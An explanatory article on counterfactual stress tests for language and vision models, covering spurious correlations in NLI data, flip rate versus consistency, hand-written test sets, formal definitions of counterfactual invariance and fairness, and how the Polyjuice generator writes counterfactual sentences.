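# Counterfactual data generation for stress-testing language and vision models

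## What is a counterfactual stress test?

A counterfactual stress test checks what a machine-learning model's predictions depend on. The tester changes one chosen feature of an input and nothing else, then compares the model's output before and after. The changed input is called a counterfactual example, and the two versions form a counterfactual pair. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) give the example of replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" in a review, which should not change the output of a sentiment classifier, a model that labels text as positive or negative. In a photograph, the edit might replace the background behind an animal.

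Counterfactual stress tests usually target a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but that the analyst judges should not affect the prediction. This judgement depends on the application. For example, film genre may predict how favourable a review is, but Veitch and colleagues point out that using it is reasonable in some applications and not in others. They also formalise the requirement as counterfactual invariance, which means that the model's output must stay the same whatever value the irrelevant feature had taken.

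### Why held-out accuracy misses the problem

Developers normally split a dataset at random, train a model on one part and report its accuracy on the other, held-out part. Both parts come from the same source, so they share accidental regularities, and a model that exploits these scores well.

The standard example is natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. For SNLI, a large NLI dataset from 2015, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. An easy way to write a contradiction is to negate something. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, one worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that words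 such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. They then trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it labelled about 53% correctly. Whether one sentence contradicts another depends on both, so most of the classifier's advantage over guessing must come from the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses.

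Held-out accuracy cannot expose a model that relies on a spurious pattern if the held-out data has the same pattern. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) counted 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is" in SNLI's training hypotheses, all labeled "contradiction". Suppose one model has learned to compare the premise with the hypothesis, while another answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "nobody is". Both would get these examples right on held-out data with the same pattern, and collecting more data in the same way would not separate them.

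Gururangan and colleagues tried to separate them by splitting the test set into an "easy" part, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a "hard" part, which it got wrong. The best of three strong models of the time scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. The gap suggests that the models relied on clues in the hypothesis, though the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. Filtering the data can create new clues. For example, removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed examples, so it becomes a clue to those labels instead.

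Sometimes the spurious feature raises the held-out score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. A model that ignored the ink would lose accuracy on data from the same clinics. But they focus on a different case, where a training procedure can return many models with equally good held-out scores and does not favour the one that behaves sensibly in other settings. They call such a procedure underspecified and show that even the random seed can determine which model it returns.

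In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same NLI data. The resulting models' accuracy on MultiNLI's development set ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. A separate test used sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, a difference that someone comparing the models only by MultiNLI accuracy would have missed.

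### Edits that keep the answer and edits that change it

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, suggest treating a feature as spurious if intervening on it would not affect whether the label applies. Negation is not spurious by that criterion, because deleting "not" from a hypothesis often changes the right answer. The analyst objects to a model predicting the label from the word without regard to the premise. A tester can check for this with two kinds of edit.

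A label-preserving edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, so the model's prediction should not change either. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) added the words "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in MultiNLI's development set. The added words are always true, so they cannot change the relation between the premise and the hypothesis, but they include a "not". Accuracy fell by about 23 points on average across six models.

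The test was designed to detect whether models treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, but Naik and colleagues found no increase in false "contradiction" answers. Instead, the models wrongly answered "neutral" more often. Naik and colleagues think this happened because the extra words made the hypothesis less similar to the premise, and the models were using similarity as a sign of entailment. The test exposed a real weakness other than the intended one, but the researchers could see this only by breaking down the errors by answer.

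A label-changing edit alters the correct answer, so the model's prediction should change too. Román Jaimes keeps the hypothesis fixed and has a large language model rewrite the premise. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", rewriting the premise to put the boys' trampoline inside changes the label from entailment to contradiction. Across the dataset, these edits make a phrase such as "nobody is" appear equally often with two conflicting labels, so the phrase no longer predicts the label.

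A model can do well on label-preserving edits and badly on label-changing ones, or the reverse. In the extreme case, a model that gives the same answer to every input passes every label-preserving test and fails every label-changing one. A more realistic example is an NLI model that ignores the premise, since no edit to the premise, relevant or irrelevant, can affect its answer. Conversely, an oversensitive sentiment model may correctly change its answer when "great" becomes "terrible" but also change it when one city replaces another.

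Label-changing edits can also mislead when they remove a spurious feature. For a premise about a man with glasses, one of the rewrites that Kaushik and colleagues collected changes "The man has no glasses" to "The man wears glasses", so the label changes from contradiction to entailment. But the edit also deletes "no", so a model that merely spots negation words might still shift toward the correct label. A label-changing edit is most informative about a spurious feature when it leaves that feature in place.

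### Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations

Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations also involve small changes to an input, and the literature often uses the same words for them. The difference is in how the edit is found. An adversarial search looks for a change that alters the model's decision while the correct label stays the same. A counterfactual explanation search looks for the smallest change that produces a different prediction, whether or not the correct label changes. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) formulates this as finding the text c that minimises the distance to an input x, subject to f(c) = y′, where f is the model and y′ is the desired new prediction. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) summarises the adversarial search as "What would break the model's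 prediction" and the counterfactual search as "What does the model consider a valid opposite example".

In a stress test, the tester chooses the edit first and then measures the model's response. This order affects how we interpret the rate of changed predictions. If a tester swaps one randomly chosen name into each review and 12% of predictions change, then 12% estimates how often such a swap changes a prediction. If the tester instead tries thousands of names on each review until one works, the share of reviews with a changed prediction may be close to 100%, but we learn little about the effect of an ordinary name. Searching for changed predictions also discards cases where the prediction should change but doesn't. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) make this criticism in *Polyjuice* of generators that look only for changed predictions. In their example, changing "kids" to "no one" in "It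 is great for kids" reverses the meaning. A model that still answers "positive" has made an error, but such a search would never return it.

### Flip rate and consistency

The prediction flip rate is the share of counterfactual pairs (x, x′) on which the model f changes its predicted label, meaning f(x) ≠ f(x′). Consistency is the share of pairs on which the model labels both members correctly, meaning f(x) = y and f(x′) = y′, where y and y′ are the correct labels.

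A model might correctly classify 90 of 100 film reviews as positive or negative. The tester then swaps an actor's name in each review, which should make no difference. Six right answers become wrong and six wrong answers become right.

| | Right after the swap | Wrong after the swap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the swap | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Wrong before the swap | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

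Accuracy is 90% both before and after, but 12 predictions changed, so the flip rate is 12%. The model was right both times on only 84 reviews, so consistency is 84%. The two accuracy figures alone are compatible with any flip rate from 0% to 20%. This is why D'Amour and colleagues distinguish contrastive evaluations, which compare matched versions of the same input, from tests that only compare average scores between datasets.

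Flip rate is practical because it needs no correct labels, only confidence that the edit was irrelevant. It should be near 0% for label-preserving edits and near 100% for label-changing ones. However, it can make a model look better than it is. In a two-class task with label-changing edits, a model that gets both members of a pair wrong has still flipped. With three classes, as in NLI, a prediction can also move from one wrong label to another. Consistency avoids these problems but requires a trustworthy label for every edited input.

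Román Jaimes's results show how much consistency can add to accuracy. The model was ELECTRA-Small, a compact language model from 2020, so the scores are not direct evidence about current large models. Its accuracy was 89.4% on SNLI's ordinary validation data and 81.6% on a set of originals and their label-changing counterparts. That decline looks moderate, but consistency, the share of pairs with both members answered correctly, was only 63.5%. Together with the 81.6% accuracy, this implies that the model got exactly one member right in about 36% of pairs and both wrong in well under 1%. Nearly all its failures were therefore split pairs, as one would expect if a model often gives the same answer to both versions. A version trained on hypotheses alone reached 49.3% accuracy on this set, but its consistency was necessarily 0% because the two members of each pair have the same hypothesis and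 different correct labels.

### Tests made by hand

Before generators were good enough to write the edits, people wrote them by hand or wrote rules to produce them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu et al., 2020) borrowed the idea of behavioural testing from software engineering and introduced a tool called CheckList. The user picks a capability, such as handling negation or names, and a type of test. An invariance test applies edits that preserve the label. A directional test applies an edit with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. A third type, the minimum functionality test, uses short new sentences with known labels instead of edits. Most of the test cases come from templates. The tool takes a template such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." and a word list for each slot, then produces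 every combination. A language model can suggest more words for the lists.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on commercial sentiment services in late 2019. Changing a place name in a tweet altered the result in 20.8% of cases for Google's service, 14.8% for Amazon's and 7.0% for Microsoft's. These failure rates are similar to flip rates but somewhat stricter, because a case counted only if the predicted label changed and its probability shifted by more than 0.1.

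The time needed per example isn't reported, but a user study allows a rough estimate. Participants had two hours, including instructions, to write minimum functionality tests for a model that detects duplicate questions. Those given the list of capabilities and the templates produced 13.5 tests on average with 198 cases each, or about 2,700 cases at under three seconds each. Those without help produced about 42 cases, at nearly three minutes each. This comparison overstates the advantage of templates, because 198 sentences from one template share a structure and carry much less information than 198 written separately. Still, the group with templates also found more bugs that they rated worth fixing, 6.2 compared with 2.2.

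Contrast sets instead rely on experts to edit each example. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked researchers who knew a dataset well, mostly its original authors, to make small edits to its test examples, usually to change the correct label. The researchers did not use a model to guide their edits, to avoid tailoring the set to one model's quirks. For most of the ten datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Sentences for grammatical parsing took about 15 minutes each because someone had to annotate the new structure.

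The models of the day did worse on the edited examples. On IMDb film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, with a consistency of 77.8%. On NLVR2, where a model judges whether a sentence is true of two photographs, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 61.1% and consistency was 30.1%. Some originals have several edits, and the model must get all of them right to count as consistent. To check whether the edited examples were harder or more confusing, Gardner and colleagues took the test themselves on four datasets, with different people from those who had written the edits. On IMDb, human accuracy was 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits. On Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, it fell by 6.8 points, so greater difficulty may explain part of the model's 15.1-point drop there.

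Kaushik and colleagues had crowd workers rewrite examples for both training and testing. They recruited US residents with a record of approved work on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and gave them a film review and the opposite label. The worker had to revise the text to fit the new label, keep it coherent and make no unnecessary changes. The researchers read every revised review and rejected about 2%. For NLI, workers revised either the premise or the hypothesis and left the other unchanged. Three other workers then checked each pair's label, which removed about 9% of the data. Revising a review took roughly five minutes, and revising an NLI sentence took roughly four. Workers earned $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per verification, and the whole study cost $10,778.14.

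BERT trained on 1,700 original reviews did fairly well on the revised ones, scoring 82.2% compared with 87.4% on original test reviews. A linear classifier fell from 80% to 51%, which is chance. The NLI results are more relevant to the negation example. BERT trained on all of SNLI scored 90.4% on original pairs, 74.3% when workers had revised the hypothesis, and 54.3% when they had revised the premise. Revising the premise changes the correct label but leaves any telltale words in the hypothesis, so those words are now paired with the wrong label. A model trained on hypotheses alone had a larger gap, scoring 53.2% on revised hypotheses and 15.4% on revised premises, far below chance. The two sets of edits may also differ in other ways, but these results are consistent with the models having learned the hypothesis writers' habits.

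Handwritten edits are expensive, and people disagree on what to change. Kaushik and colleagues found that when two workers revised the same review, the positions they edited overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% for the longest reviews. Each rewrite is one of many possible, and a model might pass on one and fail on another. Wu and colleagues add that people can systematically miss certain edits. Annotators asked to reverse "It is great for kids" may well think of "not great" but never of "great for no one".

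## When does a model count as ignoring an irrelevant feature?

Annotators can miss edits, so a definition of "ignoring a feature" has to cover every value the feature could have taken, including values for which nobody has written an edited text. Veitch and colleagues base their definition on potential outcomes, a notation from statistics for what would have happened under different circumstances. In a drug trial, for example, each patient has one potential outcome with the drug and another without it, and the researchers observe only one.

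Take a film review. X is its text, Y is the star rating that the model should predict, and Z is the film's genre, which the analyst wants the model to ignore. For each possible genre z, X(z) is the text that we would have seen had the genre been z, with all else left fixed. If the film was a comedy, X(comedy) is the review that exists, and X(romance) is the review that the same person would have written had it been a romance. The first might mention Adam Sandler where the second mentions Hugh Grant. The model f takes a text and returns a prediction. Veitch and colleagues call the model counterfactually invariant to Z if its prediction is the same for any two genres z and z′:

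f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)).

The equation has to hold "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions with probability zero.

Invariance is a strict requirement. If even one prediction in a thousand depends on genre, the model is not invariant, though a tester might accept a flip rate of 0.1%. If f returns a probability instead of a label, a shift from 0.91 to 0.90 also violates invariance. The definition does not require accuracy, so a model that gives every film three stars is invariant.

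### Does the text cause the label?

Veitch and colleagues distinguish two ways the real labels can arise. In causal data, the text causes the label. In their example, shoppers read a product review and can then vote it "helpful". Y is the number of votes, and Z might be the review's sentiment, if the analyst thinks changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" shouldn't affect predicted helpfulness. In anti-causal data, the label causes the text, as when a viewer decides a film deserves two stars and writes a review to explain why. NLI data is also anti-causal, because the crowd workers received a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it.

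Listing everything in a review that might matter, such as topic, tone and writing quality, would be impractical, so Veitch and colleagues split the text into three parts by how each part is causally linked to Y and Z. They don't tie the parts to particular words, so the entries in this table are only illustrations.

| Part of the text | Votes (Y) and sentiment (Z) | Star rating (Y) and genre (Z) |
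|---|---|---|
| Not affected by Z | The shoe size that the reviewer ordered | Complaints about the sound quality |
| Affected by Z, no causal link to Y | Cheerful phrases that voters disregard | Plot words such as "spaceship" |
| Linked to both | Extra detail from a keen reviewer that voters find useful | Genre-specific praise such as "hilarious" |

An invariant model can use only the part in the top row. Ordinary training often produces a model that also uses the middle row, even though nothing in that row causes the label or results from it. Using the middle row helps the model predict the rating because plot words reveal the genre, which may be correlated with the rating.

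Such a correlation can come from confounding, where Y and Z share an unobserved cause. For example, people who buy books might write more positive reviews than people who buy clothes, and also mark more reviews as helpful. Positive reviews would then tend to have more helpful votes across the whole shop, even if no voter cared about sentiment. The correlation can also come from selection, where Y and Z affect which examples enter the dataset. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do. Horror will then seem to predict high ratings.

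The bottom row can connect Y and Z as well. If Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies but in bad films of other genres, then among reviews that mention him, comedies will have higher ratings. This connection might be worth using. Veitch and colleagues therefore single out the case where nothing of value is at stake. They call the association between Y and Z purely spurious if the rest of the text adds no information about Y once we know Z and the part that Z doesn't affect. Writing X₀ for the unaffected part, the condition is

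P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | X₀, Z).

The Sandler example fails this condition because his name carries information about the rating beyond the genre. An artificial dataset that Veitch and colleagues built probably meets it. They drew a random bit Z for each Amazon review and used it to alter common words, such as changing "the" to "thexxxxx" when Z was 1. They then sampled the reviews so that the bit was correlated with the score. The altered words carry information about the bit and almost nothing else. The counterfactual text is also known exactly, which is rare, because the same program can produce both versions.

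Real data may not fit either structure neatly. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, calls the direction of causation "somewhat vexed", because a writer may have had the label in mind, while an annotator must read the text to choose one. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to infer the direction for star ratings by scoring the sentiment of each sentence in a review. If the rating was closer to the average of all the sentences, they assumed the writer had weighed up the experience before rating it. If it was closer to the average of the most intense sentence and the last one, they assumed the rating came first, because psychologists have found that quick judgements give extra weight to peaks and endings.

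By this measure, the text came first in 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews. This is weak evidence about any particular review, because nobody asked the reviewers which came first, and a measure with no signal might also give a fairly even split. But it suggests that treating all star ratings as anti-causal is a simplification. The direction matters because the two structures call for different statistical checks on a model. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) recommends that researchers record the direction when they collect a dataset, which is much easier than working it out afterwards.

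### Individual predictions and averages

Veitch and colleagues require the prediction to stay the same for each individual example. Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, consider this "too fine-grained" for their setting and compare distributions instead. If W stands for what we know about an example, they require

P(f(X(z)) | W = w) = P(f(X(z′)) | W = w).

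Among examples with the same known facts w, the model's predictions must have the same distribution whether we set Z to z or to z′.

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show how much the two definitions can differ. They take two fair coins, Z and U, and set the outcome to 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match (exclusive or).

| U | Outcome if Z = 0 | Outcome if Z = 1 |
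|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The outcome has a 50% chance of being 1 whichever value we give Z, so the distributions match. But changing Z changes the outcome in every row.

A sentiment model could in principle infer the genre from the actor's name, then answer "positive" for comedies when the review has an even number of words and for romances when it has an odd number. If half of all reviews have an even number of words, half of the predictions are positive in either genre, so a comparison of averages would show no difference. But replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" changes the inferred genre and not the word count, so every prediction would change and the flip rate would be 100%.

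The gap between the two definitions depends on what W includes. If W is empty, the distributional definition only constrains averages. If W includes the model's whole input, we know the actual prediction, so the distribution has a single possible value and the counterfactual prediction must equal it. Fawkes and Evans prove that the two definitions agree in this case.

For an ordinary classifier, the per-example definition seems to me to better describe what a stress test is meant to check. But it doesn't suit a chatbot that samples its answers, because two runs on the same prompt can differ.

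 Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, therefore use an approximate, distributional version for prompts x and x′ that differ only in a person's race or gender:

p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x′).

Y is now the model's written response, and H(Y) is its substance and manner, including its recommendations, assumptions and tone. The wording can change with the irrelevant feature, as long as each kind of advice stays about as likely as before. The type of output tested also matters. One of the models that Demir and colleagues trained did well on bias tests with yes/no or multiple-choice answers, but considerably worse when other language models judged its free-form responses.

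### The link to counterfactual fairness

When Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex, counterfactual invariance is the same as an older requirement. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair towards an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Formally, a prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

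P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every alternative value a′. A is the protected attribute, X is everything else we observe about the person, and U is the unobserved background. The arrow means that we set A to the given value. This looks like the distributional definition, but it conditions on the model's inputs, so by the result of Fawkes and Evans it is equivalent to the per-example one.

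To compute the counterfactual, Kusner and colleagues infer the background variables U from what they observe, set A to its new value, and recalculate everything that depends on A. In one of their examples, an insurer predicts accidents from whether someone drives a red car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of a certain racial group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else.

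A version with made-up numbers shows why the third step matters. Suppose a driver's liking for red cars equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 if they belong to the group, and their accident risk equals their aggressiveness. A driver outside the group with an aggressiveness of 2 has a liking of 2, which would have been 3 if they had belonged to the group. A model that uses the liking as its prediction of risk would therefore change its prediction from 2 to 3, while a model that subtracts 1 from the liking for members of the group would predict 2 in both cases.

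| Model | Actual driver | Only the race field changed | Race and its effects changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for red cars only | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Liking for red cars and race | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The first model is counterfactually unfair even though it does not take race as an input. The second model uses race but is fair, because it recovers the driver's aggressiveness. A tester who changes only the race field would therefore pass the first model and fail the second.

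### Minimal edits and causal counterfactuals

The same problem arises with text. Veitch and colleagues mention that a very enthusiastic reviewer might write a longer, more detailed review. If so, changing the reviewer's sentiment also changes the length, and X(z) includes both changes. Swapping "great" for "bad" changes only one word, so a model that predicts helpfulness purely from length would pass this test even though it fails the definition. Veitch and colleagues' own stress test swaps positive and negative adjectives, which they say produces only a limited set of counterfactual pairs.

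Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, consider a collection of faces in which the older people are mostly men and the younger people mostly women. Ageing turns hair grey but doesn't change anyone's gender. A picture of how a young woman would look had she been older should therefore still show a woman, probably with some grey hair. An editor that changes only the wrinkles leaves out an effect of age, while one that follows the correlations in the data may turn her into a man.

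Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, make a related distinction between the isolated and natural effects of a text's features on readers. The isolated effect of humour in a film script is its effect when the rest of the text has the same distribution with and without it. The natural effect also includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany humour, such as optimism. Isolating a feature can produce strange texts. *Text-Transport* (2023) uses natural effects because optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion, which makes the effect of optimism alone hard to interpret. Neither effect quite matches X(z), which includes the consequences of Z but not its mere correlates.

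For some features, it isn't clear what a minimal edit would be. Developers often want a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training, to ignore length. But *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that it is hard to turn a response of length 100 into a counterfactual one of length 50. The shorter version will usually omit something, in which case a lower score might be right.

The phrase "all else fixed" is also ambiguous. Suppose we ask what a lukewarm reviewer of a pair of shoes would have written had they been enthusiastic. We could keep the shoes the same and change only the reviewer's mood, or we could infer that the shoes must have been better, in which case the review would describe different shoes. Potential-outcomes analyses normally use the first interpretation. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) develops a mathematical framework that allows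 both, in which the modeller specifies how much the actual and imagined worlds share.

A causal counterfactual is closer to the definition, but it requires more assumptions. Pan and Bareinboim prove that images and their labels almost never determine the counterfactual image, and that also knowing which features cause which others isn't enough. A minimal edit avoids most of these assumptions, but it tests only whether the model responds to the particular words or pixels that were changed. The result is often useful, as long as the tester doesn't report it as invariance to sentiment or age in general.

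### When is invariance worth having?

Suppose that enthusiasm leads reviewers to write in more detail, and that shoppers find detail helpful. A model that is invariant to sentiment must then ignore the extra detail. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that an invariant model excludes such information even when it would help in every setting where the model might be used. Such a model seems like a poor choice for a shop that wants to show its customers the most useful reviews.

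The analyst could allow some routes from Z to the prediction and forbid others, letting sentiment act through detail but not through cheerful adjectives. Kusner and colleagues mention path-specific versions of fairness that work this way. Quinzan and colleagues avoid them, partly because it can be hard to decide which paths to allow. A simpler option is to define Z as the choice of adjectives instead of the reviewer's sentiment. The detail then no longer depends on Z, and swapping adjectives reasonably approximates the causal counterfactual.

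A strictly invariant model also has less information to use when Z is a broad feature, such as race or sex, that has shaped much of a person's life. Fawkes and Evans prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only variables that Z doesn't affect. If Z affects every variable, the only invariant functions are constant, like the model that gives every film three stars. In some exceptions the effects of Z cancel exactly, as they do in the red-car example, which has continuous variables, but a developer can't count on that.

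Data alone are not enough to determine which features a model should ignore, because correlation with the label is a poor guide to relevance. Eisenstein illustrates this with short restaurant reviews such as "the pizza turned out to be delicious". If reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive label, but replacing it with "sushi" wouldn't change the correct answer. If negated and plain phrases are equally common in positive and negative reviews, "wasn't" predicts nothing on its own, yet deleting it from "wasn't disappointing" reverses the meaning. Eisenstein argues that spuriousness has no meaningful definition without domain knowledge.

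Even with a complete causal model, deciding which features should be irrelevant would require a value judgement. Kusner and colleagues take the list of protected attributes as given. Demir and colleagues had to make a judgement for each of about 2,500 prompt pairs that differ in race or gender. Using a policy they developed with domain experts, they labelled a pair "invariant" if both prompts should get the same response, "dependent" if a correct response requires the demographic information, and "agnostic" if either is acceptable. They treated positively framed requests as invariant by default, and labelled a pair "dependent" only if they could cite the specific content that should differ. They describe these labels as contestable normative claims and plan to release the prompt pairs without them.

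## How does Polyjuice write counterfactual sentences?

People can write only a few edits for each sentence, and they tend to miss some kinds of edits. Polyjuice, which Wu and colleagues released in 2021, automates this work. It is based on GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on pairs of similar sentences, so that it writes a variation of a given sentence instead of continuing it.

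Most earlier generators served a single purpose, such as finding edits that change a model's prediction. Polyjuice writes a varied pool of edits without any information about the task or the model under test, and users then select the ones that suit their purpose. Wu and colleagues separate generation from selection because the same edit can matter in one task and not in another. For example, changing "great" to "not great" reverses the label in sentiment analysis but should make no difference to a model that sorts reviews by type of product.

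### The prompt

A training prompt has four parts, with special markers between them. For the edit from "It is great for kids" to "It is not great for children", the parts are:

1. the original sentence, "It is great for kids."
2. a control code that names the kind of change, here "negation"
3. the new sentence with blanks, "It is ___ great for ___."
4. the words that fill the blanks, "not" and "children"

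GPT-2 generates text from left to right, so each part influences the ones after it. A user can supply only the original sentence and let the model write the other three parts. For more control, the user can also supply the code, or both the code and the blanks.

Including the original sentence in the input helps keep Polyjuice's edits relevant. T5, another language model that can fill blanks, receives only the words outside the blank. When Wu and colleagues blanked out "for kids", T5 filled the blank with "idea" and "to meet you", which fit after "It is great" but have nothing to do with the original. Polyjuice produced "for any audience" and "for kids yet adults can enjoy".

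### The control codes

There are eight control codes. The examples below show what each can do to the sentence "A dog is embraced by the woman."

| Code | Change | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| negation | Adds or removes a negation | A dog is not embraced by the woman. |
| quantifier | Changes a number or quantity | Three dogs are embraced by the woman. |
| shuffle | Moves or swaps phrases | A woman is embraced by the dog. |
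| lexical | Replaces one word or noun phrase, keeping the part of speech | A dog is attacked by the woman. |
| resemantic | Replaces a short phrase, keeping the remaining structure | A dog is wrapped in a blanket. |
| insert | Adds a short phrase | A dog is embraced by the little woman. |
| delete | Removes a short phrase | A dog is embraced. |
| restructure | Changes the grammatical structure | A dog is hugging the woman. |

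The codes describe the form of an edit and don't reliably indicate its effect on the meaning, so a tester can't infer from the code whether an edit preserves the label. A lexical edit can keep the meaning by replacing "kids" with "children", or change it by replacing "embraced" with "attacked". The restructure example switches the sentence from passive to active, but it also changes the meaning because the dog is now doing the hugging.

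### Training on paired sentences

Wu and colleagues took most of their sentence pairs from six existing datasets. These include the film reviews that Kaushik and colleagues' workers revised, Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets, a collection of machine-translated paraphrases, and WinoGrande, a set of commonsense puzzles in which paired sentences differ by one word. They also searched three other datasets for sentences that happened to be similar.

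Polyjuice's training data leaves out some data related to the later tests, including the NLI revisions and the duplicate questions. Training and test data are less cleanly separated for sentiment, because the revised film reviews stayed in the training data.

None of these pairs came with a control code, so Wu and colleagues wrote rules that assign one by comparing the grammatical analyses of the two sentences. For example, a change to a word such as "not" or "supposedly" counts as negation, and moving words from one place to another counts as a shuffle. If a pair contains several changes, it gets the code for the change that alters the meaning most, as measured by SBERT, a model that converts text into vectors for comparison. In the example about kids, adding "not" alters the meaning more than replacing "kids" with "children", so the code is "negation".

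The researchers kept at most 10,000 examples of each code from each dataset so that common edits would not dominate. The resulting 186,451 pairs were still unevenly distributed, with 44,750 lexical changes, 9,549 negations and only 3,462 changes of quantifier. Wu and colleagues argue that negation and quantifiers need fewer examples because they involve a small set of words. Another 32,529 pairs had a ninth tag, "global", which is not among the codes offered to users.

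They then turned each pair into several prompts with blanks of different sizes. The edit above can also become "It ___ great ___", with the answers "is not" and "for children", or a single blank that covers the whole sentence. Training on different blank sizes lets users choose how much of a sentence the model rewrites. There were 657,144 prompts, or about 3.5 per pair, and fine-tuning GPT-2 on them for ten passes took about eight hours on two graphics cards.

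### One sentence through the pipeline

The documentation for Wu and colleagues' software uses "It is great for kids." as its example. With no control code and no blanks, the listed outputs are "It is bad for kids too.", "It's great for kids." and "It is great even for kids."

With the negation code and the blanked sentence "It is ___ for kids.", the first listed output is "It is not great for kids." The second keeps the original wording and adds "but not for anyone" at the end, and the third adds "but not for any adults".

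These additions come after "kids", where there was no blank. Either the model sometimes adds text outside the blanks or the documentation doesn't match the code. A mismatch is possible, since the example call is set to return one sentence and the documentation lists three.

A filter then removes nonsense by using an unmodified copy of GPT-2 to score the original and edited sentences. It drops the edit if its log-probability is more than 10 points lower, either for the whole sentence or for the changed part. If the logarithms are natural, this means the edit must be about 22,000 times less probable than the original, a lenient threshold that users can tighten. But the filter measures only how likely the words are, so it can pass sentences that make little sense. For example, the documentation's output includes "It is great for kids but not for anyone" even with a stricter threshold of 5.

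In the last step, selection, someone testing a sentiment model might use "It's great for kids" as a label-preserving edit and "It is bad for kids too" as a label-changing one. The third negation is harder to use because people may disagree on whether a review is positive if it says a product is great for kids but not for adults.

### Does Polyjuice make the requested change?

To test the control codes, Wu and colleagues compared Polyjuice with a GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned on the same prompts without codes. For each code, they gave both models 300 prompts and checked the top three outputs for each. Polyjuice succeeded if at least one output showed the requested kind of change. For the model without codes, they counted how often that kind of change appeared without being requested.

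The codes raised the success rate by 26 percentage points on average. Negation improved most, from 5% to 47%, and quantifier changes improved least, from 50% to 56%. Even with the codes and three attempts, Polyjuice failed to produce a negation for more than half of the prompts.

Some of these failures were unavoidable. Nothing that fills the blank in "a dog is embraced by a ___" can negate the sentence, and "the movie is good" has nothing to shuffle. Others came from patterns the model had learned. Given "two dogs are running", it tended to change "two" regardless of the code. The same rules were used to assign the training codes and to judge the outputs, so the success rates also depend on those rules.

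To measure fluency, Wu and colleagues asked crowd workers whether sentences were "likely written by native speakers". The workers accepted 78% of Polyjuice's edits to film-review sentences, 76% of its edits to questions and 86% of its edits to NLI sentences. The researchers don't report how the workers rated unedited sentences, so it is unclear how many of the rejections were due to Polyjuice. They also found that Polyjuice's edits were closer to the originals than ordinary GPT-2's text and more diverse than the word substitutions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

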